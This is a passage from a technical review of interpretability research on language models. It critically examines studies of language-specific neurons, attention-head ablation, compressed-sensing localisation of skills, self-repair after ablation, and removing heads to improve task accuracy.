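where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts have extreme values. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. Another, with a relevance of 9 on half of the texts and 11 on the other half, has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible, although its total relevance is a hundred times as large. So the method can miss neurons on which a language constantly relies. Le and Li normalised the values within each layer and selected neurons above a fixed threshold. In their written algorithm the threshold applies only to the target language, which would allow a neuron with high kurtosis in every language to qualify for all of them.

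They then silenced the selected neurons and combined two quantities into a score called LangSpec-F1. Let Δ be the fall in performance on the target language, Δ′ the largest fall on any other language, and S the original performance on the target language. Then

precision = Δ / (Δ + Δ′)

recall = Δ / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on three multiple-choice tests. Each random set has as many neurons as the sets for the same language.

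| Neurons silenced | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
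| Random, English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

Silencing the LAPE neurons hardly affected accuracy, and they scored lower than random neurons. CRANE's Vietnamese neurons scored highest. Their Δ was 14.9 points and the largest fall in another language was 10.6 points, which gives a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.40.

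These neurons are far from specific to Vietnamese. All three tests offer four options, so chance accuracy is 25%. The Vietnamese set reduced Vietnamese accuracy to chance and removed about half of the model's advantage over chance in English. The English and Vietnamese sets lowered accuracy by almost the same amount in English (11.0 and 10.6 points) and in Chinese (6.7 and 6.5 points), and differed only in their effect on Vietnamese. Both sets probably contain many neurons that the model needs in any language. The Chinese set lowered Vietnamese accuracy more than Chinese accuracy and scored below random neurons.

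LangSpec-F1 can also be high when silencing neurons harms every language. If a model performed equally well in every language, a set of neurons whose silencing reduced every score to zero would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a LangSpec-F1 of 0.67, which is higher than any set in the study achieved. Random neurons are active in all languages, so silencing them does a little damage in each, which helps explain how they can score higher than neurons chosen by LAPE.

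The languages ranked differently when GPT-4o graded written answers. The Chinese set had a LangSpec-F1 of 0.46 and the Vietnamese set 0.13. The Vietnamese set scored low because it reduced the English score by 1.1 points and the Vietnamese score by 0.2, but the unaltered model scored only 1.9 out of 10 in Vietnamese, so that score could not fall much. The English set had a LangSpec-F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.44 for random neurons.

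Le and Li then silenced the same neurons in the chat version of LLaMA-2. Silencing the Vietnamese set lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 40.7% to 28.7% and English accuracy only from 47.2% to 44.3%, so the set was more specific in the chat model than in the base model where they had found it. The other two sets were less specific. The English set's LangSpec-F1 dropped from 0.33 to 0.11 on the multiple-choice tests. In written answers, silencing the English set lowered the English score from 8.0 to 5.9 and the Vietnamese score from 7.0 to 3.2. Some Vietnamese neurons seem to keep their function through chat training, but Le and Li report no random control for the chat model.

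### Languages and academic subjects

If models have neurons for languages, they might also have neurons for subjects such as biology or history. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for both in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, and separately compared four groups of subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

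For each neuron, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the absolute value of its activation in each category, then divided each average by the sum of all four to get the neuron's share for that category. A neuron with averages of 0.9 in Chinese and 0.1 in each of the others has a share of 0.75 for Chinese, while one with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each category. They set aside the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall and silenced the 2% with the highest shares for one category. They then subtracted the damage done by silencing an equal number of random neurons.

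| | Languages and code | Academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.60 | 0.65% to 1.14% | none of 939,008 |
| Average damage to the same category | 1.82 to 3.37 nats | 12 to 18 points of accuracy |
| Average damage to other categories | −0.06 to 0.01 nats | 3 to 8 points of accuracy |

A nat is a unit of log-probability, and each additional nat of error divides the typical probability of the correct token by 2.7. The largest effect was in Mistral-7B, where silencing the Chinese neurons raised the error on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, which divides that probability by about 5,300. The error on English text rose by only 0.013 nats. The sets of neurons for different languages hardly overlapped, largely because the selection rule requires a share above one half, which a neuron can have in only one category. The sets for different subjects hardly overlapped either.

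A probe could identify the subject group of a question with more than 85% accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the information is present but that no separate group of neurons supports it. Antverg and Belinkov drew the same distinction for grammatical properties.

The result for subjects is less clear than this conclusion suggests. Armstrong and colleagues call the damage to subjects "flat", but silencing a group's neurons lowered accuracy much more in that group than in the others. They also state that the damage to the same group was at most 2.4 times the damage to the others in every model. This contradicts their ranges. The smallest damage to the same group was 12.1 points, so the model with 3.1 points of damage to other groups must have had a ratio of at least 3.9. The ratios for languages and subjects are also not comparable, because they measured languages by log-probability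 and subjects by accuracy. The absence of any neuron with a share above 0.60 is firmer evidence of a difference.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the models on 150 of the maths problems in GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Neurons silenced | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
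| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |

Silencing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than silencing random ones, although the problems are in English. The effect is large in all three models, but its size is uncertain because there was only one random set and an accuracy near 30% on 150 problems has a standard error of about 3.7 points. In Qwen, silencing random neurons happened to raise accuracy, which makes the effect look larger. The fall is 17.3 points from the random condition but only 12.0 from the intact model. Armstrong and colleagues mistakenly call their figures for Qwen conservative for this reason.

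They infer that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons. A simpler explanation is that some of these neurons may respond to digits, brackets and operators, which are common in both code and worked solutions. Comparing arithmetic written in digits with the same arithmetic written in words would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Whether the training data explains the difference

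Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tokens in the training data. Chinese and English texts share few tokens, so training on one mostly changes weights that the other doesn't use, and separate groups of neurons develop. Biology and physics questions share much of their English vocabulary, so training on them changes the same weights.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because nobody trained models on different data and compared them. Relative to silencing random neurons, silencing Chinese neurons changed maths accuracy by −10.0 points in Llama, −1.3 in Qwen and +0.7 in Mistral. As evidence, Armstrong and colleagues say this order matches how much Chinese mathematical text they presume each model saw. They give no figures for this text, and the difference between Qwen and Mistral is well within the margin of error. One would also expect Qwen,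 from the Chinese company Alibaba, to have seen more Chinese mathematics than Llama.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They transliterated Hindi, Chinese and other languages into the Latin alphabet and used LAPE to find neurons for both versions. If the neurons represented the language itself, the two lists should largely agree. In Llama-3.2-1B, their overlap was usually below 0.3, even though the words were the same. The neurons found for transliterated text also had almost no overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words of a sentence, which destroys its grammar but keeps its tokens, changed the lists much less. LAPE neurons therefore appear to depend mainly on which tokens a text contains. Verma and colleagues also found that generation depended most on units that stayed the same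 when the text's surface form changed.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) may be a counterexample. Using activation entropy, the researchers found neurons associated with particular cultures that were largely distinct from the neurons for the corresponding languages. But they chose in advance to select 1% of neurons for culture, so the method would have produced a list in any case. Texts about one culture also share names and other words, so the result is consistent with the token explanation.

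### Using negative activations

A neuron can also distinguish a language by being less active in it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that uses the full range of activations. For each neuron, it measures how much the activation distributions of every pair of languages overlap, from 0 (no values in common) to 1 (identical). It then splits the languages into two groups whose distributions overlap as little as possible. If the overlap is small enough, the neuron counts as specific to the smaller group.

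Suppose a neuron's activation is between −0.2 and 0 in English and between 0.5 and 0.9 in French and Chinese. LAPE would treat it as a neuron for French and Chinese. The new method would label it an English neuron, because its activation in English differs from its activation in the other languages.

The method also replaces a neuron's activation with its average in the other languages instead of setting it to zero, which makes a big difference in some languages. The table shows the increase in error, in nats, on Wikipedia text in the same language for Llama-3.1-8B.

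| Language | LAPE neurons | At zero | At other languages' average | New method's neurons | At zero | At other languages' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Japanese | 871 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

About 70% of the new English neurons have a negative average activation in English, usually close to zero. Zeroing them therefore changes little, while raising them to their level in other languages does a lot of damage. To test whether any shift of this size would do the same, the researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the error by 0.013 nats on average across the seven languages, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

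But the model does almost equally well in English with these neurons at zero, so the English result does not show that it needs them for English. Raising them may instead act as a signal that the text is in another language. In a steering experiment that supports this reading, the researchers tried to make the model continue English text in one of six other languages. This worked in 75% of cases with the English neurons that have negative activations, in 15% with those that have positive activations, and in 1% with LAPE's English neurons.

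Chinese appears to have hardly any neurons of its own in this analysis because most of the neurons assigned to it are also assigned to Japanese. Replacing the activations of 232 neurons assigned to both languages raised the error by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between predicting text and choosing an answer. Suppose a model gives four Vietnamese answers log-probabilities of −20, −22, −23 and −25. If silencing some neurons lowers all four by 10, perplexity in Vietnamese rises sharply but the model still chooses the first answer. Silencing neurons that mainly control the form of the output can therefore greatly increase perplexity without changing which answer the model chooses. This fits the finding that many LAPE neurons are in the last layers, and the answer about Everest, which was sensible but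 in the wrong script and language.

Even so, silencing LAPE neurons can lower accuracy on tasks. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B in seven languages, replacing the neurons' activations with their average for the other languages. Accuracy on Belebele, a reading test, fell by 2.75 points in the target language and 0.07 in the others. On MGSM, which requires written solutions to maths problems, it fell by 6.96 points in the target language and 0.88 in the others. Intervening on the neurons found by the paper's new method lowered target-language accuracy by 4.94 points on Belebele and 9.44 on MGSM.

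A small effect like this is easy to miss. Belebele has 900 questions per language, so the standard error is 1.6 points at 37% accuracy, and LLaMA-2 was only 12 points better than guessing in Vietnamese to begin with. The newer study had 6,300 answers. Intervening on the LAPE neurons made 392 correct answers wrong and 219 wrong answers correct, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

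The methods also select different kinds of neurons. LAPE selects neurons that are rarely active in other languages, so silencing them can do little harm there. It excludes any neuron that is often active in several languages, however important that neuron is. CRANE has no such restriction, and silencing its neurons does more damage to performance in both the target language and the others.

The number of silenced neurons matters too. Armstrong and colleagues contrast their large effects with the small ones in earlier work, but they silenced 2% of all neurons for each language, or 9,175 in Mistral-7B. Tang and colleagues' counts for Chinese in LLaMA-2 7B add up to only 583. Armstrong and colleagues also found a large effect when they silenced fewer neurons: silencing 2,293 raised Mistral's error on Chinese by 6.09 nats. But that is still about four times Tang and colleagues' total.

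The results suggest that a model uses some neurons mainly to read and write a particular language or script, and that understanding and reasoning in that language depend largely on neurons shared with other languages. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. The best evidence for the second is that the neurons that lower multiple-choice accuracy most in one language also lower it in others, which CRANE shows for only one model.

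### What alignment training changes

Languages already come to share more neurons during pretraining. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracked the neurons for individual concepts in BLOOM-560M, such as the concept expressed by "house", "casa" and "Haus", and found that they became more alike across languages as training went on. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) also found growing overlap in three sizes of BLOOM, but with sudden drops, especially in the smaller models.

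Multilingual alignment continues this process through fine-tuning. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned to solve maths problems in ten languages. The model wrote several solutions to a problem in a language such as Chinese, and a translation model scored how well each matched the model's English solution. Training with LoRA then made the better matches more likely. This differs from attempts to improve a model's weaker languages by training or amplifying only the neurons specific to those languages.

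Zhang and colleagues modified LAPE to separate language-specific neurons, which are often active in exactly one of the ten languages, from language-related neurons, which are often active in two to nine. Before alignment, the languages other than English averaged 613 language-specific and 2,006 language-related neurons each. English had 46 and 603, perhaps because most of the neurons it uses are active in all ten languages and so belong to neither kind.

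In one experiment they aligned only Chinese and German with English. Average accuracy on MGSM rose from 57.8% to 63.6%, and languages outside the training improved too, with Russian rising from 59.2% to 71.2%. On average, Chinese and German each lost 37 language-specific neurons and gained 232 language-related ones. The languages without alignment training changed almost as much, losing 36 and gaining 205. These gains overlap because a neuron that becomes active in five languages is counted once for each.

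After alignment, the early layers had more language-specific and language-related neurons, and the last layer had fewer. The middle and last layers had more neurons that were active in all ten languages.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the newly shared neurons help the untrained languages. They did not test this by silencing those neurons in the aligned model or restoring their old weights, so the sharing could equally be a side effect of better performance. The changes are also small, with about 96% of the language-specific neurons the same before and after alignment. When they located the neurons in an unchanged model using a different set of maths problems, only 81% stayed the same.

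## Removing attention heads to see which ones a task needs

Testing every attention head in a model by ablation is much easier than testing every neuron. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 1,024 heads and about 459,000 neurons. Michel, Levy and Neubig tested BERT's 144 heads this way in 2019, and most of them contributed little, according to Kadem and Zheng. In the same year, Voita and colleagues gave each head a switch and trained the model to keep as few heads on as possible. Both groups could remove most heads without a severe loss of performance. Later researchers have looked for a few heads that a particular task cannot do without.

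### Locating heads with a few hundred runs

The obvious method is a greedy search. The experimenter removes each head on its own, selects the one whose removal lowers accuracy most, and repeats the search on the model without that head. Finding five heads among 1,024 takes about 5,120 evaluations of the model. Stopping after the first round and selecting the five heads whose removal lowered accuracy most takes 1,024 evaluations.

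Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, reduced this to between 100 and 200 by removing many heads at once. To find the heads for school maths in Llama 3.1 8B, they ran the model 100 times on 100 questions from GSM8K. In each run they set the outputs of a different random 2% of the heads, about 20, to zero. They then fitted

accuracy = β₀ + x₁m₁ + x₂m₂ + … + x_N m_N

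where m is 1 for a head that was off in that run and 0 for one that was on. The coefficient x estimates how much accuracy changes when that head is off. With 1,024 coefficients and only 100 runs, many solutions fit equally well, so they used a Lasso, a linear regression with the L1 penalty described earlier, which sets most coefficients to zero. The located heads are the five with the most negative coefficients.

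Suppose accuracy is normally about 75% but falls to 45% in runs 12 and 60. If one head was turned off in both runs, and the other heads turned off in those runs were also off in runs with normal accuracy, the first head is the likely cause. Bair and colleagues balanced the runs so that every head was off about equally often.

According to compressed sensing theory, the number of runs needed to find k important items among N grows in proportion to k ln(N/k). For five heads among 1,024, this expression is about 27, which must be multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise and the design of the runs. The table shows how many percentage points Llama 3.1 8B loses on each task when the five heads found by each method are removed.

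| Method | Evaluations | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| One round, each head alone | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Lasso with balanced runs | 100 or 200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

The Lasso does about as well as testing every head alone, though worse than the greedy search. The table leaves out the evaluations needed to choose the Lasso's settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying every combination of 100, 200 or 300 runs with 1%, 2% or 5% of heads turned off. Doing all nine searches from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head alone. The Lasso takes fewer evaluations only if the experimenter already knows good settings or reuses runs.

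Using so few runs also makes the list of heads unstable. With 100 runs and 2% of heads off in each, a given head is off about twice. If every head is off exactly twice, a given head has nearly a one in five chance of being off in the same two runs as another head, because there are 4,950 possible pairs of runs. The regression cannot separate the effects of two such heads. With 100 runs, the Lasso's top five heads for maths contained, on average, a third of the five heads that did most damage when removed alone. With 300 runs, they contained just over half.

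Removing just two heads, head 21 of layer 16 and head 13 of layer 15 (counting from zero), lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. In earlier work on arithmetic in the same model, Nikankin and colleagues found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Finding the same heads with two very different methods is good evidence that the search finds something real.

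### How specific the heads are

Bair and colleagues located heads in six instruction-tuned models. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after they removed five heads, averaged over three random seeds. The coding test is MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

| Model | Maths, before | Maths, after | Code, before | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 10.1 | 32.2 | 25.3 |
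| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 24.8 | 46.2 | 35.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 37.8 | 58.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 22.1 | 37.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 22.5 | 36.0 | 0.0 |

The largest fall in maths was 60.5 points, in Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its maths score by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and hardly affected code. Bair and colleagues did not match these random heads by layer, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. The result also does not depend on setting outputs to zero, since replacing the maths heads' outputs with their averages lowered the score by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 when they were set to zero.

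To test whether the heads are specific to their task, the researchers averaged each model's scores on four other tests: HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (academic subjects). Removing the maths heads lowered this average by at most 1.3 points in any model, and removing the code heads lowered it by at most 3.7. Some individual test scores fell further. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the code heads lowered the HellaSwag score from 80.4% to 71.3%.

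Another difference is that the four tests are multiple-choice, while GSM8K and MBPP require the model to write a solution. A head that helps keep a long answer on track would therefore look like a maths or code head. Results on a second dataset largely rule this out for maths, since removing the heads found on GSM8K lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on multiple-choice arithmetic questions by 60.2 points. It remains possible for code, because HumanEval, the second coding test, also requires the model to write programs.

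The heads that mattered for one dataset did not always matter for a second. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the GSM8K score by more than two thirds but the arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%. In that model, the heads seem to help with some part of word problems other than calculation.

The results for swearing and rhyming are less reliable. Bair and colleagues measured swearing by counting the swear words in answers to 12 prompts. In Qwen 2.5 14B, swearing fell by 32.6 points, with a standard deviation of 30.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a single head cut the count by 81.8%, but removing that head along with four others from the one-round search cut it by only 59.9%.

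### Universal heads and the effect of model size

The search sometimes returned heads that many tasks need. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them from the lists, so the remaining heads are task-specific partly because of this filter. Universal heads are in the first two layers. Removing one from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score from 78.5% to 1.2%, its scores on both coding tests to zero, and its average on the four general tests by 37.9 points. The model repeated a sentence from its own reasoning, or answered every programming problem with the same function for finding prime numbers.

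Zero ablation may exaggerate how much these heads matter. At least one of them attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text, so it probably adds nearly the same vector every time. Zeroing the head removes that constant part along with anything that varies. Bair and colleagues report mean ablation only for the maths heads, although that check matters more for the universal heads.

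They also conclude that larger models localise skills more strongly, but the table gives this little support. Qwen 2.5 14B lost far fewer points in maths than the 7B version. The Llama models show the opposite trend to the one they claim, with the 8B losing 52% of its original maths score, the 3B 62% and the 1B 69%. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, which counts in favour of their conclusion. However, the models are hard to compare because their scores probably reflect answer format as well as ability. Before any ablation, Qwen 2.5 14B scored lower on GSM8K than the 3B version.

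*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looked for attention heads that help to settle the meaning of ambiguous words, for example by attending from "lamb" to "marinated". Removing such heads impaired performance more in a model with 14 million weights than in one with 410 million. The larger model had more candidate heads, spread over more layers, so the remaining heads may have compensated for those removed.

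Questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity give better evidence that model size has an effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing one first-layer head lowered the biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, about what guessing would give, and lowered the MMLU score similarly. Scores on maths, code and ARC-Challenge hardly changed. Because ARC-Challenge is also a multiple-choice science test, this suggests that the head handles a way of posing questions rather than the knowledge itself. Llama 3.1 8B had no such head. Removing the five heads found for each subject lowered its scores by only 0.5 to 3.2 points, so switching off a few heads would not remove dangerous knowledge from this model.

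Bair and colleagues describe the task-specific heads they found as necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they kept only a task's own heads and removed most of the others, and the model performed poorly, though they give no figures. This test is severe because it also removes the universal heads, which the model needs to write a coherent answer. A fairer test would keep the universal heads and measure how many more the task needs. Because the study examined only finished chat models, it also does not show whether the task-specific heads formed during pretraining or later, as some heads do during reasoning training.

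### When the effects do not add up

The regression assumes that removing several heads does as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, directly tests this in a small model with 128 heads, trained on children's stories. Some stories contained a code word that the model was later asked to repeat. Xu looked for candidate heads whose output at the question came to vary in many directions across examples as the model learned the task. Four heads in the first layer stood out, and they attended to the place where the code word first appeared.

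| Heads removed | Accuracy (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | |
| Head 3 | 83.1 | 1.2 |
| Head 6 | 80.7 | 3.6 |
| Head 14 | 77.2 | 7.1 |
| Head 15 | 59.6 | 24.7 |
| All four | 15.1 | 69.2 |
| Four others in the same layer | 84.7 | −0.4 |
| All 16 in the layer | 12.9 | 71.4 |

The losses from removing each of the four heads separately add up to 36.6 points, but removing all four together causes a loss of 69.2 points. Heads 3 and 6 look almost irrelevant when removed alone. The obvious explanation is that the heads are redundant, so when one is missing, the other three still retrieve the code word.

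Accuracy can behave this way even without backups. A model gives the answer with the highest logit, the raw score that it converts into a probability. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 3, and each of four heads contributes 1 to that lead. Removing any one head leaves a lead of 2, so the model still answers correctly. Removing all four leaves −1, so it answers wrongly, even though the effects on the logits add up exactly. Xu reports only accuracy for this experiment, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

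*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured both quantities in models that take images, for heads that favour what a model already knows over what a picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 such heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases removing any one head alone would not have changed the answer. Removing single heads still reduced the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, much as in the invented example. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% of the changed answers required removing more than one head, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. How widely a skill is spread over heads can therefore differ greatly between models.

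The losses from removing heads one at a time can also add up to more than the loss from removing them together. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing either of two universal heads in the second layer lowers the GSM8K score by about 77 points. Removing both cannot lower it by more than 78.5 points, which was the model's original score.

The method of Bair and colleagues is poorly suited to finding redundant heads. With 2% of the heads turned off, two particular heads are off together in one run out of 2,500, so 100 runs have only about a 4% chance of including the pair. If either head can do the job alone, both get a coefficient near zero. The method therefore finds heads that the model cannot replace and can miss others that take part in the task. The greedy search is somewhat better at finding redundant heads because it tests the remaining heads again after each removal, which may be why it did more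 damage on all four tasks. Some of the heads that Bair and colleagues list may also not matter. They say that a task usually has fewer than five specific heads, and that they removed five to allow for noise in the search.

Xu also trained the model from six random starts, and the method picked a different set of heads each time. Removing the heads picked for a second model had no effect on the first model, described above. In the second model, removing its own four heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, and removing the heads with the same numbers as those picked for the first model lowered it to 25.1%. Xu concludes that both models use the same first-layer heads. But head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, and Xu reports no control that removes other first-layer heads from the second model, so removing any four of them might have lowered accuracy as much.

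### Self-repair

Removing one part of a network can also change what the remaining parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They measured each attention layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should usually be larger because later layers may also depend on the layer's output.

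Later layers partly made up for the removal of an attention layer in two ways. A later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than it had before the removal. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally push the leading answer down, also did so less when that answer had weaker support. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier group had suspected that this self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause.

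Self-repair also occurs for single heads and on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, calculated it as a head's direct effect on the logit minus the fall in the logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the logit.

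Part of the repair comes from how a transformer rescales the residual stream. Before computing its logits, the transformer divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so whatever remains has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15 and a head supplies 0.5 of it. Without the head the logit would be 14.5, but if the divisor shrinks by 2%, it is about 14.8, and more than half of the loss seems to disappear. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

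This kind of repair does little to restore the answer's lead, because the logits of competing tokens also grow by 2%. If removing the head cuts the lead from 3 to 2.5, rescaling brings it back only to about 2.55. A score based on one token's logit may therefore suggest much more repair than a score based on the lead. Zero ablation makes the problem worse. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, zeroing its output shrank the divisor every time, while substituting its output from other text did so 91% of the time.

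When a head is removed, other parts of the network change their output, which compensates for the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removed three heads from GPT-2 small that copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Two later heads that normally suppress such copying accounted for 39% of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that compensate in the same way. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. They observed that different prompts involved different neurons, so there is no fixed set of backups to remove along with the head.

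More recent work suggests that apparent self-repair after a head is removed may be the network's ordinary behavior rather than a response to damage. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream when nothing has been removed. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, and it reversed more when that contribution was stronger. The cosine similarity between successive contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Removing a head would then leave the next layer with less to reverse, which would look like repair. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented.

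How to interpret a single head's score depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Ablation measures the damage that remains after any repair, which is what someone who plans to remove a skill needs. But the score can badly mislead someone who wants to know which heads the intact model uses, because a head may be responsible for most of the model's performance on a task and still have a small effect when removed. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the more important parts are likely to be more robust to ablation. Rushing and Nanda are less worried, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Those heads would still stand out if repair hid half of their effect, so the mistakes would mostly concern borderline cases. The large drops that Bair and colleagues report fit this view, since they occurred despite whatever repair took place.

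### Removing heads to improve a task

If later parts of a network suppress what earlier parts contribute, removing the right heads might improve performance on a task. Xu's control heads may be an example. Removing them raised accuracy from 22.1% to 34.0% on a harder version of the code-word task, with longer gaps and distracting words. *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) searches for such heads systematically.

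For each of three models with about 3 billion weights, the researchers first removed each head on its own and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried removing every pair and every group of three from these ten, 165 combinations in all, and chose the best set of one to three heads. Finally, they tested removing that set on questions not used in the search. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after removal.

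| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| Code (MBPP) | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

All 12 results improved, which is unlikely to happen by chance. SmolLM3 gained 13.1 points on arithmetic without any training, which removed 44% of its errors. Nine of the 12 gains were small, between 1.3 and 2.5 points, and the smallest gain on code was eight more correct programs out of 500.

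The results don't show that the removed heads were interfering with the skill. A model that answers "yes" too often on BoolQ would score higher after any change that made it answer "no" more often. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation predicts that removing the heads makes the model worse at other tasks, but they report no scores for other tasks after the removal.

### A model of two conflicting tasks

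Training should remove a head that only does harm, so Nguyen and colleagues asked how a harmful head could survive. They built a very small attention model with three heads and trained it on two tasks. U, V and W are random signals, each either 1 or −1, and a, b and c are fixed positive numbers.

- Task A gives the model U and V, and the right answer is bV.
- Task B gives the model U and W, and the right answer is aU + cW.

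The model's answer is a weighted sum of the signals, w₀U + w₁V + w₂W. Task A requires w₀ = 0, because U is irrelevant there, while task B requires w₀ = a. The model has only one w₀ for both tasks, so training on an equal mixture sets it to a/2. If a is 2, then w₀ is 1, and the model is off by 1 on every question in both tasks. No other weights would give a smaller average squared error.

Each weight is the sum of contributions from the three heads, and the best total could be divided among them in any way. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random values puts almost all of each signal in one head. That head is equally likely to be any of the three. A head's contribution is roughly a product of four trained numbers, and each number grows faster when the other three are larger. A contribution that starts slightly larger therefore grows faster than the others. Learning stops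 when the total is right, which happens before the other heads can catch up.

Suppose U's head carries neither V nor W. Removing that head sets w₀ to 0 and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. With a = 2, the squared error falls from 1 to 0 on task A but rises from 1 to 4 on task B, so the model improves on A but loses the best compromise between the two tasks.

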